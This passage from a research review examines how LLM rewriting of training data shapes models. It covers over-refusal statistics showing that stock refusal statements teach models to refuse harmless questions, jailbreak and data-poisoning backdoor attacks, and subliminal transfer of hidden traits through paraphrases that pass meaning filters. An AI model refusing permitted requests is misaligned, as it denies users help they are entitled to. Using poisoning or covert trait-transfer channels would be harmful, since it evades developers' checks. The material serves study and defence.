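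The safe prompts in XSTest, a standard test of false refusals, are harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The prompts in MaliciousInstruct are harmful. A good model would answer all of the safe XSTest prompts and none of the MaliciousInstruct prompts. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Safety replies in the training data | XSTest prompts answered | MaliciousInstruct prompts answered |
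| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal statement, then rationale | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% | 4% |
| Refusal statement only | 48% | 2% |
| One of 15 refusal statements, then rationale | 55% | 2% |
| Refusal statement in the middle of the rationale | 58% | 3% |
| Refusal statement after the rationale | 60% | 4% |
| Rationale only, requested act not named | 66% | 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 6% |
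| Rationale only, requested act named | 80% | 5% |

The other three base models also gave far fewer false refusals without the refusal statement. Their compliance with the XSTest prompts rose from 37–49 percent to 65–75 percent.

Several of these edits would look like formatting changes to a developer. Moving the refusal statement from the start of the reply to the end raised compliance on XSTest by 21 points for Llama and by 10 to 24 points for the other models. A rewriter told to put the main point first would move the refusal statement to the start, which could make the trained model refuse more harmless questions.

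Naming the requested act in the rationale also helped, raising XSTest compliance by 12 to 14 points in all four models. For example, one specific rationale begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal", while its vaguer version begins "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal". GPT-4o-mini softened offensive sentences when asked only to paraphrase them, so a cleaning pass could plausibly make rationales vaguer too.

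A rewriter told to be concise might keep the refusal statement and cut the rationale. Training on refusal statements alone did more damage as the amount of safety data grew. Increasing the safety set from 256 to 2,048 examples lowered Llama's compliance on XSTest from 48 to 16 percent when the examples contained only refusal statements, but compliance stayed at about 70 percent when they contained only rationales.

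### The cost in safety

Removing the refusal statement slightly increased Llama's compliance with harmful requests, from 2 to 6 percent on MaliciousInstruct. Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable. When GPT-5.1 judged the same comparison, compliance rose only from 0 to 2 percent.

The increase is small but fairly consistent. The researchers compared the two kinds of training in four models, each with four sizes of safety dataset. Compliance on MaliciousInstruct was higher without the refusal statement in 13 of these 16 comparisons, equal in one and lower in two. The largest gap was in Mistral with 512 safety examples, where compliance was 12 percent without the statement and 3 percent with it. AdvBench, the other set of harmful requests, showed no such pattern.

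On jailbreak benchmarks, which include harmful requests worded to get around a model's safety training, models trained only on rationales were also about as safe, on average, as models trained on both rationales and refusal statements. Llama and Mistral did worse when trained only on refusal statements, so removing the explanation from a refusal can make a model less safe as well as less helpful.

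The XSTest figures overstate how often the models withheld an answer. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any refusal, disclaimer or ethical caution, even if it then answered the question. For example, when asked how to shoot a goal in football, one model apologised for having no physical abilities and then gave tips, and the judge counted this as a refusal. With a looser definition, the rationale-only Llama's compliance was 81 percent instead of 71. The researchers don't report the looser figure for the other variants. Models trained on refusal statements probably open more of their answers with an apology, so the strict definition may also exaggerate the gap between them and the other models.

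Human annotators agreed well with the strict judge, with a kappa of 0.81, but they checked only replies from the rationale-only Llama.

### Why one sentence causes false refusals

Kim and Kim argue that a stock refusal teaches a model to react to keywords. If every training prompt that mentions killing has a reply that begins "I'm sorry", the model can predict that opening from the word "kill" without working out what the user wants. An explanation of why the request was refused is harder to predict from one word because it depends on the particular request.

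To test this, they measured how certain each model was about the first token of its reply. If $p(v)$ is the probability of starting with token $v$, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

$$H_1 = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

This measure is zero when the model is certain of its first token. On XSTest prompts, Llama averaged 0.25 after training with refusal statements and 0.84 after training with rationales alone. These figures alone are weak evidence, because any model trained to start its refusals with the same few words will be more certain of the first word.

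In a second, more informative test, the researchers blanked out one prompt token at a time and measured how much the entropy changed, which shows which words the model relied on. They then classified these influential words by hand for 79 XSTest prompts. The words carried the meaning of the question in 78 prompts for the rationale-only Llama, but in only seven for the model trained with refusal statements. For that second model, the influential words were risky ones in 48 prompts and had little meaning in the other 24. The paper does not report whether the people classifying the words knew which model they came from.

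Putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale cut Llama's XSTest compliance from 71 to 44 percent, even though the phrase has nothing to do with safety. This supports the idea that repetition matters as much as the refusal itself. A rewriter that adds a friendly opening to refusals could have a similar effect. The effect might be weaker if the rewriter also added the opening to ordinary replies, because the phrase would no longer distinguish refusals from answers.

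Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised Llama's compliance from 39 to 55 percent, which is a reason to be cautious about cleaning passes that make a dataset's style uniform. But varied statements didn't help Gemma on XSTest, and they made Mistral less safe, raising its compliance on AdvBench from 1 to 10 percent.

Length does not seem to explain the results. Rationales cut to their first sentence were almost as short as the refusal statements (an average of 98 characters, compared with 89), but Llama still answered 74 percent of the XSTest prompts after training on them.

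### When a pass changes only some rows

Most of these experiments made the same change to every safety reply. A cleaning pass is more likely to change some refusals and leave others alone. In one experiment that is closer to this, Kim and Kim started with rationales alone and added a refusal statement only if the prompt contained a particular word, such as "drug" or "money". Each version of the experiment changed about 51 rows, or 4 percent of the training examples.

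They then tested the models on 50 harmless prompts for each word. The table shows Llama's compliance.

| Word in the prompt | No refusal statements | Statements added for this word | Statements added for a different word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

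Changing 4 percent of the rows made the model refuse more harmless questions containing the chosen word. Each word had only 50 prompts, and the smallest drop in compliance (for "kill") was three prompts, but compliance fell for the chosen word in all five cases and in all four models.

The effect sometimes spread to other words. In Llama, compliance on "money" prompts fell from 60 to 42 percent even when the refusal statements appeared only in replies about something else. In Gemma and Qwen, compliance on the other words usually fell too.

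An overall average can hide this kind of damage. Across all five words, Llama's compliance fell only from 75 percent to between 68 and 71 percent, but on "money" prompts it fell by as much as 24 points. A developer would need to test each topic separately to notice the damage, particularly because rewriters refuse some topics more often than others.

No experiment in the paper changed a random selection of refusals. If a rewriter moved or deleted refusal statements regardless of topic, the model would have no single word to associate with the change, so the effect might be weaker and more evenly spread.

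### How far the refusal results generalise

The main experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and only 256 safety examples, but the pattern also held for models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and for up to 2,048 safety examples. Llama-3.1-70B answered 50 percent of the XSTest prompts after training on both parts and 75 percent after training on rationales alone.

The study's use of base models is a bigger limit. Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer false refusals than any version in the study, answering 85 percent of the XSTest prompts, and it complied with 4 percent of the MaliciousInstruct prompts. Its training data is not public, but its results show that a full training process can produce better results than 256 refusals.

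The study also had no model trained on the untouched safety replies, so it can't show what the first rewrite, into the standard format, did by itself. That rewrite probably changed little in most rows, since 222 of the 256 original replies already had a refusal followed by a rationale. For the other 34 rows, the instructions allowed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to write a missing refusal or explanation.

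### Warnings added to the prompt

An added warning can interfere with learning even when the answer in the training data is correct. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Rendering Data Unlearnable by Exploiting LLM Alignment Mechanisms*, used this effect to protect text from people who train models on it without permission. They had GPT-5.1 write severe warnings of 50 to 100 characters, then placed a randomly chosen one before each question in the training set and left the answers unchanged. In one example, a warning that a product could cause serious injury came before "What happens if you rub an old lamp?"

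They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of factual questions, with and without the warnings, and had GPT-5.1 judge the answers.

| Question set | Correct after normal training | Correct after training with warnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 63.4% | 38.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 61.0% | 41.5% |
| SimpleQuestions | 55.3% | 26.5% |
| FreshQA | 39.7% | 4.0% |

The loss was 20 to 36 percentage points. Larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, also scored poorly after training on data with warnings.

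Zhang and Sun's explanation is that the warnings make the model treat ordinary questions as dangerous. They found layers of the network that had almost no influence on ordinary answers after normal training but became active after training with warnings. When they moved these layers into the normally trained model, it failed on the same questions but did about as well as before on unrelated ones. This is good evidence that the change is in those layers, but weaker evidence that safety training is responsible, because the experiments don't include a comparison with harmless sentences of the same length. Putting any irrelevant sentence before the question during training and leaving it out during testing might cause some of the loss. The main comparison also has no score for the model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the model failed to learn or lost knowledge it already had.

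A rewriter's accidental caveats should cause much less damage of this kind, because they are milder than these warnings and usually relevant to the answer. Zhang and Sun designed the warnings to disrupt training, and they were severe, irrelevant and present in every row. An earlier version of the paper has an even more extreme example, with a sentence offering ways to create acid rain before the question about the lamp.

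The warnings were also in the prompt, whereas most cleaning passes change only the target. A caveat in the target has a more direct effect because the model learns to write it. The results therefore suggest how much added warnings can disrupt learning in an extreme case, but they don't show how often a model trained on extra caveats would add them to its own answers. They are most relevant to passes that rewrite prompts as well as targets.

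A later cleaning pass might not fix the problem. Zhang and Sun told a language model to paraphrase the training examples without changing their meaning, and the results changed by less than 3 percent. A faithful paraphrase would keep the warning, because nothing in the text marks it as a mistake.

### Self-distillation and safety

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even if the new data is harmless, and rewriting the targets first can reduce this loss. The self-distillation method of Yang and colleagues is an early example from 2024. It has three steps:

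1. The model receives a question and its original answer, with the instruction "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response."
2. A simple check compares the two answers. For maths problems, it extracts the final answer from the rewrite and keeps the original text if the answers differ.
3. The same model trains on the resulting targets.

Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7b-chat gave safe replies to 99.8 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench. After fine-tuning on one of seven datasets, the rate was 81 to 98 percent with the original targets and 87 to 99 percent with the rewritten ones. The difference was larger when the researchers added a string of text designed to break the model's safety training. Under this attack, the model gave safe replies 88.9 percent of the time before fine-tuning.

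| Fine-tuning data | Safe under attack, original targets | Safe under attack, rewritten targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenFunctions (tool use) | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| MagiCoder (code) | 83.7% | 88.7% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 54.8% | 65.6% |
| OpenHermes (mixed tasks) | 61.5% | 87.5% |
| LIMA (mixed tasks) | 58.1% | 78.1% |
| Alpaca (mixed tasks) | 52.7% | 86.2% |
| Dolly (mixed tasks) | 26.5% | 72.7% |

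Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to targets in the model's own style, which require smaller changes to its weights. In support, they found that rewriting more of the rows led to smaller weight changes and better results on both safety and general tasks.

These results are consistent with the damage from altered refusals, because most of the rewritten rows were ordinary tasks. OpenHermes had been filtered to remove refusals, and rewriting its targets still raised safety under attack by 26 points. A developer could rewrite the ordinary rows and leave the refusals unchanged, which might keep most of the benefit without changing how the model learns to refuse. Neither study tested this combination.

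The way Yang and colleagues measured safety has two weaknesses. They identified safe replies by matching keywords, so a model that refused in unusual words could look unsafe. They also didn't test whether models refused harmless requests, so a model that refused more requests of every kind would have scored well. However, the models trained on rewritten targets did much better in a general comparison of helpfulness on most datasets, so they had not just started refusing everything.

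The rewrites were also not always accurate. One that explains how to take parts of a list in Python wrongly states that `a[-2]` returns the last two elements, when it returns only the second-to-last. The check on final answers works for maths but can't detect an error like this. A dataset can therefore help preserve a model's safety training while teaching it false information.

The method also depends on the model rewriting its own training text. A different model would write targets in its own style, which might reduce the benefit, and even its accurate paraphrases could pass on some of its traits.

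### Deliberately rewriting refusals

Rewriting can also improve refusals. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) has models turn unhelpful replies to sensitive prompts into safe, useful ones. The model first rewrites the prompt to remove harmful details and bring out a legitimate need the user might have. It then uses the rewritten prompt to revise its original reply. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, compares the two replies, and the pipeline keeps the revision only if it is more helpful. The model then trains on the original prompts with the revised replies as targets.

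When asked for the typical fashion sense of people of a particular race, Llama-3.1-8B originally refused because of concerns about stereotyping. With SHARD, a transformation pass, it gave an overview of different cultures with suitable caveats.

Most of the seven models gave more helpful replies after training. Llama-3.1-8B did best. The judge preferred its new replies in 89.7 percent of cases and its old ones in 9.1 percent. Training the same model on replies revised by the much larger Qwen3.5-122B produced a slightly lower win rate of 83.4 percent, so a stronger rewriter was not necessarily better.

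Unlike the other models, the two Mistral models did not improve consistently. When Mistral-7B rewrote its replies without any further training, the judge preferred the originals more than twice as often as the rewrites on both datasets. The model mostly repeated the pattern of its first reply. The researchers suggest that a small model may struggle to use both versions of the prompt and the old reply at the same time.

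Rewriting was most useful when the first reply was probably a refusal. Before training, the judge preferred the rewritten reply 63 percent of the time on the most harmful prompts and the original 21 percent of the time. On harmless prompts, it preferred each version about 32 percent of the time. Rewriting every reply would therefore risk changing many answers without making them more helpful.

The same judge selected the training data and measured the results, which could have favoured SHARD. Manoranjan and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other judges and report that both agreed. In a check on 50 comparisons, Gemma matched the majority of human raters 75.5 percent of the time on helpfulness and 81.6 percent on harm.

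SHARD's filter requires a revision to be more helpful than the original but doesn't separately require it to be as safe, so a revision that became more helpful by adding dangerous detail could pass. The researchers tested for this afterwards with Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier not used in the training, which rated between 91.5 and 100 percent of SHARD's replies as safe.

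## Traits of the rewriting model carried by accurate paraphrases

A rewriting pass could keep the meaning of every row and still change the trained model in unintended ways. Most sentences have many accurate paraphrases, and the rewriter chooses which one enters the dataset. Training on thousands of these choices can give the new model some of the rewriter's traits, even if the text never mentions them.

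*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) named this effect, in which a "student" model acquires a trait of a "teacher" model from text unrelated to the trait. In the paper's best-known experiment, a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Teachers trained to behave badly in many situations also passed that behaviour on through numbers.

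### An experiment with faithful paraphrases

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether ordinary sentences could carry a trait in the same way if their meaning stayed fixed:

1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates, avoiding animals.
2. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, served as the teacher. Its system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the task) told it to love one animal and think about it all the time. A neutral teacher was the same model without this prompt.
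3. Each teacher paraphrased every sentence 15 or 16 times at temperature 1.4, which makes word choice more varied. The instructions demanded a faithful paraphrase and told the model "You are a lens, not a filter".
4. GPT-4o-mini scored how well each paraphrase kept the meaning, from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only scores above 0.95. They also removed refusals, comments and any paraphrase containing a word linked to the animal. For dolphins, these words included "ocean", "swim" and "fins".
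5. The researchers fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases from each teacher, then asked each student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

The table shows how much more often a student named the animal when its teacher loved that animal than when its teacher was neutral. Both students' data went through the same filters. The researchers repeated the experiment for dolphins and eagles with 1,000 sentences disparaging the animal, such as one that calls a dolphin's appearance bloated and displeasing.

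| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Disparaging sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | Not tested |

The elephant and wolf results are statistically significant but could still be flukes. The significance tests measure variation between questions, and a second training run might give different results. The dolphin and eagle effects are much larger, and each appeared with two separate sets of sentences.

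Training a student model on paraphrased insults about dolphins increased its preference for dolphins, but only when the teacher model that wrote the paraphrases had a strong preference for dolphins. After training on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults, the student named dolphins 34.4 percent of the time, close to the original model's 31.8 percent, so frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the effect.

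However, the insults didn't make the neutral teacher's student like dolphins less. Gisler and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing is too mechanical to put much pressure on a model's preferences. The experiment therefore shows that the teacher's preference can pass to a student through hostile text, but not that it would overcome text that actually pushed the student the other way.

### Checking for leaks in meaning

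The simplest alternative explanation is that the paraphrases expressed the teacher's affection and the judge missed it. To test this, the researchers had a second model, GPT-5-mini, score 4,000 paraphrases for each combination of teacher and sentence set for dolphins and eagles. For the disparaging sentences, they also instructed it to look for softened or reversed sentiment. It rejected 1.1 to 2.1 percent of the paraphrases the first judge had accepted.

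Among the rejected paraphrases of disparaging sentences, the researchers found seven by the dolphin-loving teacher and two by the eagle-loving teacher that softened or reversed the original. The seven equal 0.3 percent of the number of accepted paraphrases by the dolphin-loving teacher. In one, a sentence about ecosystems benefiting from "reallocating dolphin budgets" became one about "redirecting funds towards dolphins". In another, dolphins that had competed "violently" for mates were "passionately vying" for them. Others look more like clumsy paraphrasing than affection for dolphins. For example, a sentence saying that dolphins sickened the writer became one saying that something made the dolphins ill.

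At that rate, the 10,000 training pairs would include about 30 such sentences, which seems too few to explain an 18-point change. But this estimate includes only errors that the second judge caught, so it would miss any mild softening that both judges overlooked, and no human checked the accepted paraphrases systematically. The first judge also accepted several paraphrases that began with "Sure!" or "Certainly!", despite instructions to give any added comment a very low score.

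The teachers' wording differed in ways unrelated to the animals. The eagle-loving teacher used "countless" 24 times and "decide" 29 times in its filtered paraphrases, while the neutral teacher used each word once. These words come from a list of the largest differences, and some large differences would occur by chance. Gisler and colleagues did not test the differences statistically or establish which word choices carried the preference.

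In number sequences, the effect comes mainly from the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues call these divergence tokens in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, and they make up roughly 5 to 18 percent of the text. A paraphrase might have similar positions wherever two synonyms fit equally well, but nobody has confirmed that those positions carry the trait.

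### The steering-vector explanation

Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not why a student that learns a teacher's choice of numbers would also learn to love owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the student learns a steering vector. This is a fixed list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the model's activations, the internal values the model computes as it reads text.

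If $h(s, x)$ stands for the original model's activations when it reads system prompt $s$ followed by task $x$, the teacher's vector is the average change that the trait prompt causes:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right]$$

The student's vector is the average change that training causes, with the neutral prompt before and after:

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right]$$

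The teacher's and student's vectors grew closely aligned during training. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the number sequences prevented nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the change along the student's vector after training removed more than half of the trait, so the vector explains most but not all of the effect.

According to this explanation, the vector makes the teacher more likely to write owl-related words, which a filter can remove. It also slightly changes which ordinary words or numbers the teacher chooses, in a way peculiar to that model, and a filter for meaning leaves those choices in place. The student can imitate them by learning the same vector, which also gives it the preference for owls.

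The explanation also accounts for cases where transfer failed. Researchers tested 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B. For four of them, adding the animal's vector directly never made the model name the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. Transfer also failed between different models. When Qwen2.5-7B passed a preference for cats to another copy of itself, the student named cats 67.7 percent of the time, up from 2.0 percent before training. For students of other sizes from the same Qwen family, the rate changed by less than four percentage points in either direction, and for most of them by less than one.

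Blank and colleagues found the same mechanism in paraphrases. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to love tigers and had it paraphrase Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset. A student model trained on the paraphrases picked up the preference. This experiment is closer to a cleaning pass than the one with invented sentences, because the model rewrote real training data.

### The LoRA explanation

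Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular way of fine-tuning. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the model's original weights $W_0$ unchanged and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ determines how many weights the method trains, and $\alpha$ scales the update. The effect was strongest at a middle rank. Qwen students of a cat-loving teacher named cats 10.7 percent of the time at rank 2, 39.0 percent at rank 8 and 1.2 percent at rank 256. The rank with the strongest effect differed between animals. Nief and colleagues suggest that at some ranks the student learns the preference that produced the numbers more easily than the pattern of numbers alone.

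The transfer also depended on the system prompt. With Qwen's usual system prompt in both training and testing, students of a teacher that favored wolves named wolves up to 50.4 percent of the time. When the researchers left the system prompt out of the test, the same students named wolves at most about 13 percent of the time.

Both explanations predict little or no transfer of an animal preference under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's weights, and both groups found none. On the LoRA account, the effect disappears. On the steering-vector account, the student still learns the vector, but usually too weakly to change its answers, so a stronger trait might transfer. Blank and colleagues found some evidence of this when they added vectors directly to the teacher instead of using a system prompt. Traits such as talking like a pirate then transferred to students under full fine-tuning,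 though less often than with LoRA.

Traits can also transfer without LoRA in at least some kinds of network. A small image classifier can learn to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher's outputs that have nothing to do with digits, even when training adjusts all of the classifier's weights.

The two groups also disagree about whether transfer depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Blank and colleagues found no transfer in language models trained with plain gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, while Nief and colleagues found about as much transfer with it as with the usual optimiser. Nief and colleagues also found almost no transfer in Llama 3.1, but they used numbers instead of paraphrases, and different animals, so this doesn't directly contradict the paraphrase result.

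Neither explanation can be checked against the dolphin experiment, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The result fits both explanations if the service uses LoRA, but would be hard to reconcile with the LoRA explanation if it uses full fine-tuning.

### Transfer in a cleaning pass

A trait can probably pass from the rewriter to the trained model in this way only if both come from the same original model, as they do in self-distillation. But a model that rewrites text without special instructions is like the neutral teacher, with no extra trait to pass on. The risk is greater if developers have added something to the rewriter, such as further training or a persona. For example, a rewriting prompt that begins "You are a cautious safety reviewer" might make the trained model more cautious even if every rewrite is accurate, though nobody seems to have tested this.

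Ordinary rewriters probably have a weaker effect than these teachers. Most of the experiments use a system prompt that tells the model to fill its answers with love for an animal, while a real rewriter's habits mostly come from training. When Blank and colleagues used training rather than a prompt to make a teacher prefer cats, the student still acquired the preference, but less strongly, naming cats 19.2 percent of the time.

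The change of prompt may also reduce the transfer of traits. In the dolphin experiment, the student trained on the same paraphrasing instructions that the teacher had received. In a cleaning pass, the rewriter receives its instructions and the old reply, while the trained model normally receives only the user's question. Schrodi and colleagues found that just rewording the prompt between teacher and student mostly suppressed the transfer.

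A preference for dolphins is harmless, and none of these papers tested whether refusal habits pass through paraphrases. The steering-vector explanation makes this plausible, because other researchers have found a single direction in models' activations that controls refusal. If that direction behaves like the animal vectors, a rewriter that refuses too readily could pass on the habit by paraphrasing replies unrelated to refusal, such as replies about cooking.

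A student can acquire a different trait from its teacher's, so testing only for the rewriter's own trait might not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) therefore compares each teacher trait with many possible student traits. A trait may also persist across successive models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each student became the teacher of the next, and traits that reached the first student usually faded slowly or held steady.

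### Rewriting to remove poisoned content

Rewriting can also remove a hidden signal. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) use rewriting to defend against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. Some of these examples create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. The researchers have a language model rewrite all the data before training. In the strongest version of the defence, they also give the rewriter similar harmless examples as a guide.

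The table shows how often the trained models gave harmful replies after each kind of attack. The backdoor figures are averages over four models and five attacks, measured on prompts with the trigger. The other figures are for Llama-3.1-8B after training on 5,000 examples, 2 percent of which were harmful and contained no triggers.

| Defence | Backdoor attacks | Poison without triggers |
| --- | --- | --- |
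| None | 74.6% | 72.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 41.0% | 73.3% |
| Rewriting with safety instructions | 40.2% | 49.2% |
| The same, with harmless examples | 30.7% | 33.4% |

Paraphrasing helped against backdoors, probably because it often changed the trigger's exact words. It did not help Llama against poison without triggers. The harm in that kind of poison lies in the meaning, which a faithful paraphrase preserves, so the rewriter has to change what the text says to remove it.

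Rewriting replaces the attacker's wording with the rewriter's, which could also carry a signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* notes that earlier work had transferred even backdoors subliminally. Halloran and Bhatt used a rewriter that had been modified not to refuse requests, which is practical for a dataset full of harmful text. If the trained model were closely related to the rewriter, it might become less willing to refuse. Even with the best defence, Llama complied with 33.4 percent of harmful requests, compared with 2.1 percent before the attack. Leftover poison could explain the whole increase, but the experiments can't rule out a contribution from the rewriter.

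A rewriter from an unrelated model family would be less likely to pass on hidden traits, but using one could lose some of the benefits of self-distillation.

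## Instructions and temperature settings for the rewriting model

Stricter instructions make a rewriter more faithful, but none of the prompts researchers have tested stopped it from changing the meaning of some texts. Lower temperatures reduced errors in some experiments and increased them in others. Limiting what the rewriter can change probably gives better protection than stricter instructions or lower temperatures. The tests of prompts and temperature used texts such as news articles and scientific findings. The work on limited editing used real training data, but only web text for pretraining.

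### A hundred rounds of translation

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models translate English texts into another language and back, 100 times in a row. The texts were news articles, book summaries and film scripts of 100 to 200 words. To measure factual accuracy, the researchers split the resulting texts into individual facts and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whether the original supported each one.

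Small changes added up to different stories. One article originally said that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from his lorry and wrote off a passing car. After two rounds of translation through Thai, the article said the slabs had only damaged the car. After ten rounds, it said a bus was fined, and after 100, it said a small car received $50,000 in compensation. In the hardest version of the experiment, two models shared the work of translating the text through four other languages in each round. After ten rounds, only about 5 percent of the facts still matched the original.

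The researchers then compared three prompts, using Llama-3.1-8B and 30 news articles:

- **Simple:** translate the text.
- **Base:** translate the text, preserve all of its meaning and return only the translation.
- **Constrained:** do the same, but also "do not add, omit, or modify any details", and keep the tone and style as close as possible.

More of the original facts and wording survived when the prompt was more constrained. Some of the difference may have little to do with meaning, because the simple prompt did not forbid introductions or comments, and any that the model added would have become part of the text for the next round. The other two prompts both forbade introductions, so the difference between their results is better evidence that the extra instructions helped.

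Lower temperatures also preserved more. The researchers ran the French chain at five temperatures from almost 0 to 1. At the lowest, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, while at 1 it kept falling. One article reported that UEFA, European football's governing body, had fined the English and Irish associations because of booing during the national anthems. After 100 rounds at the lowest temperature, the article still mentioned the fines and the booing. In the version produced at 0.5, the anthems had been "insulted", and in the version produced at 1, UEFA had sanctioned the associations over unspecified "incidents".

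However, the stable result at a temperature near zero is weaker evidence about a single pass. At that temperature, a model gives almost the same output every time it receives the same input. Once a round trip returns the text unchanged, all later rounds will too, so errors stop building up even if the text is already wrong. A cleaning pass normally runs once, so the first round or two are the relevant ones, and even the lowest temperature lost some accuracy there.

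The study's three models are another reason for caution, because they had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024, and newer models are much better at preserving text. Mohamed and colleagues also ran chains in which the models rephrased English text, which is closer to cleaning than translation is. The wording drifted there too, fastest when three models took turns. But the researchers tested different prompts and temperatures only on translation.

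### Instructions to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues tested prompts on a task closer to cleaning. They took the scientific findings that models had paraphrased or rewritten as news, and added three instructions to the prompts, one at a time:

1. "Preserve semantics of the original text."
2. "Do not hallucinate."
3. "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text."

With all three in place, the share of outputs whose certainty changed fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news. These are averages over five models.

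The instructions to preserve semantics and avoid hallucination reduced both increases and decreases in certainty by similar proportions, so the outputs overall still leaned towards sounding more certain. Adding the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases nearly equal. Across all the steps, the share of paraphrases that became more certain fell from 26.7 to 19.4 percent, while the share that became less certain fell only from about 24 to 21 percent.

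A cleaning pass should preserve the certainty of individual sentences as well as the average across the dataset. With the full prompt, a dataset could sound about as certain overall as the original even if two in five of its sentences had become more or less certain. Many of those changes are probably slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only clear shifts in the news task, without the extra instructions, the rate was between 4.3 and 15.6 percent, depending on the model.

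A cleaning prompt might get better results than these, because the new instructions conflicted with the paraphrasing prompt's rule against copying phrases and with the journalistic style of the news task.

Results from the radiology prompts also hint that specific instructions help. The prompt for simplifying a sentence included rules to preserve all clinical information, add no findings or interpretations, and omit no medically important details. The prompt for paraphrasing had no such rules. Simplifying changed certainty in an average of 21 percent of sentences, compared with 30 percent for paraphrasing, even though simplifying sounds riskier. The two tasks differ in other ways, so this is not a direct test of the rules.

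An instruction to be concise is likely to do harm. Belem and colleagues found that shorter outputs were more likely to sound more certain than the original, which makes sense because hedges take up words. But keeping the length the same doesn't solve the problem, as the "minimal" essay edits showed. For several models, 45 to 55 percent of the news rewrites sounded more certain even when their length was within one word of the original's.

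### Conflicting results on temperature

For most of their experiments, Belem and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and left out the least probable tokens at each step. They then repeated the scientific tasks with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. Certainty distortion rose by 9 to 20 percent, depending on the model, with the largest increase in Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the additional changes made the text sound more certain.

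The two studies measured different errors, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the translation results. A check of individual facts might miss a change from "the drug may reduce pain" to "the drug reduces pain", which is exactly the kind of change the certainty judge is meant to detect.

The type of error doesn't fully explain the conflict, however, because lowering the temperature increased one kind of overstatement and reduced a closely related one. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examined how models summarising a study can turn a result about the people studied into a general claim, such as changing "the drug helped patients in this trial" to "the drug helps patients". Summaries with generalised conclusions were 76 percent less likely at temperature 0 than at 0.7.

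Both results are possible because temperature only strengthens or weakens a preference the model already has. At each step, the model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, known as its logit. The software turns these scores into probabilities using the temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a rewriter has only two options, "reduces" with a logit of 2.0 and "may reduce" with a logit of 1.5. (A real model would choose between "reduces" and "may" first, but the arithmetic is the same.) The table shows how often the rewriter would drop "may", and what would happen if the logits were swapped.

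| Temperature | Hedge lost when "reduces" scores higher | Hedge lost when "may reduce" scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 12% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

If the model prefers the confident wording, cooling removes more hedges. If it prefers the hedge, cooling protects it.

Across a dataset, greedy decoding can drop more hedges than sampling at temperature 1, even when the model's bias toward confident wording is modest. If dropping the hedge is more likely in 60 of 100 hedged sentences and keeping it is more likely in the other 40, always by the margin in the table, the model would drop about 52 hedges at temperature 1 and 60 with greedy decoding. This could explain the results of the certainty experiments, but Belem and colleagues did not compare the models' logits.

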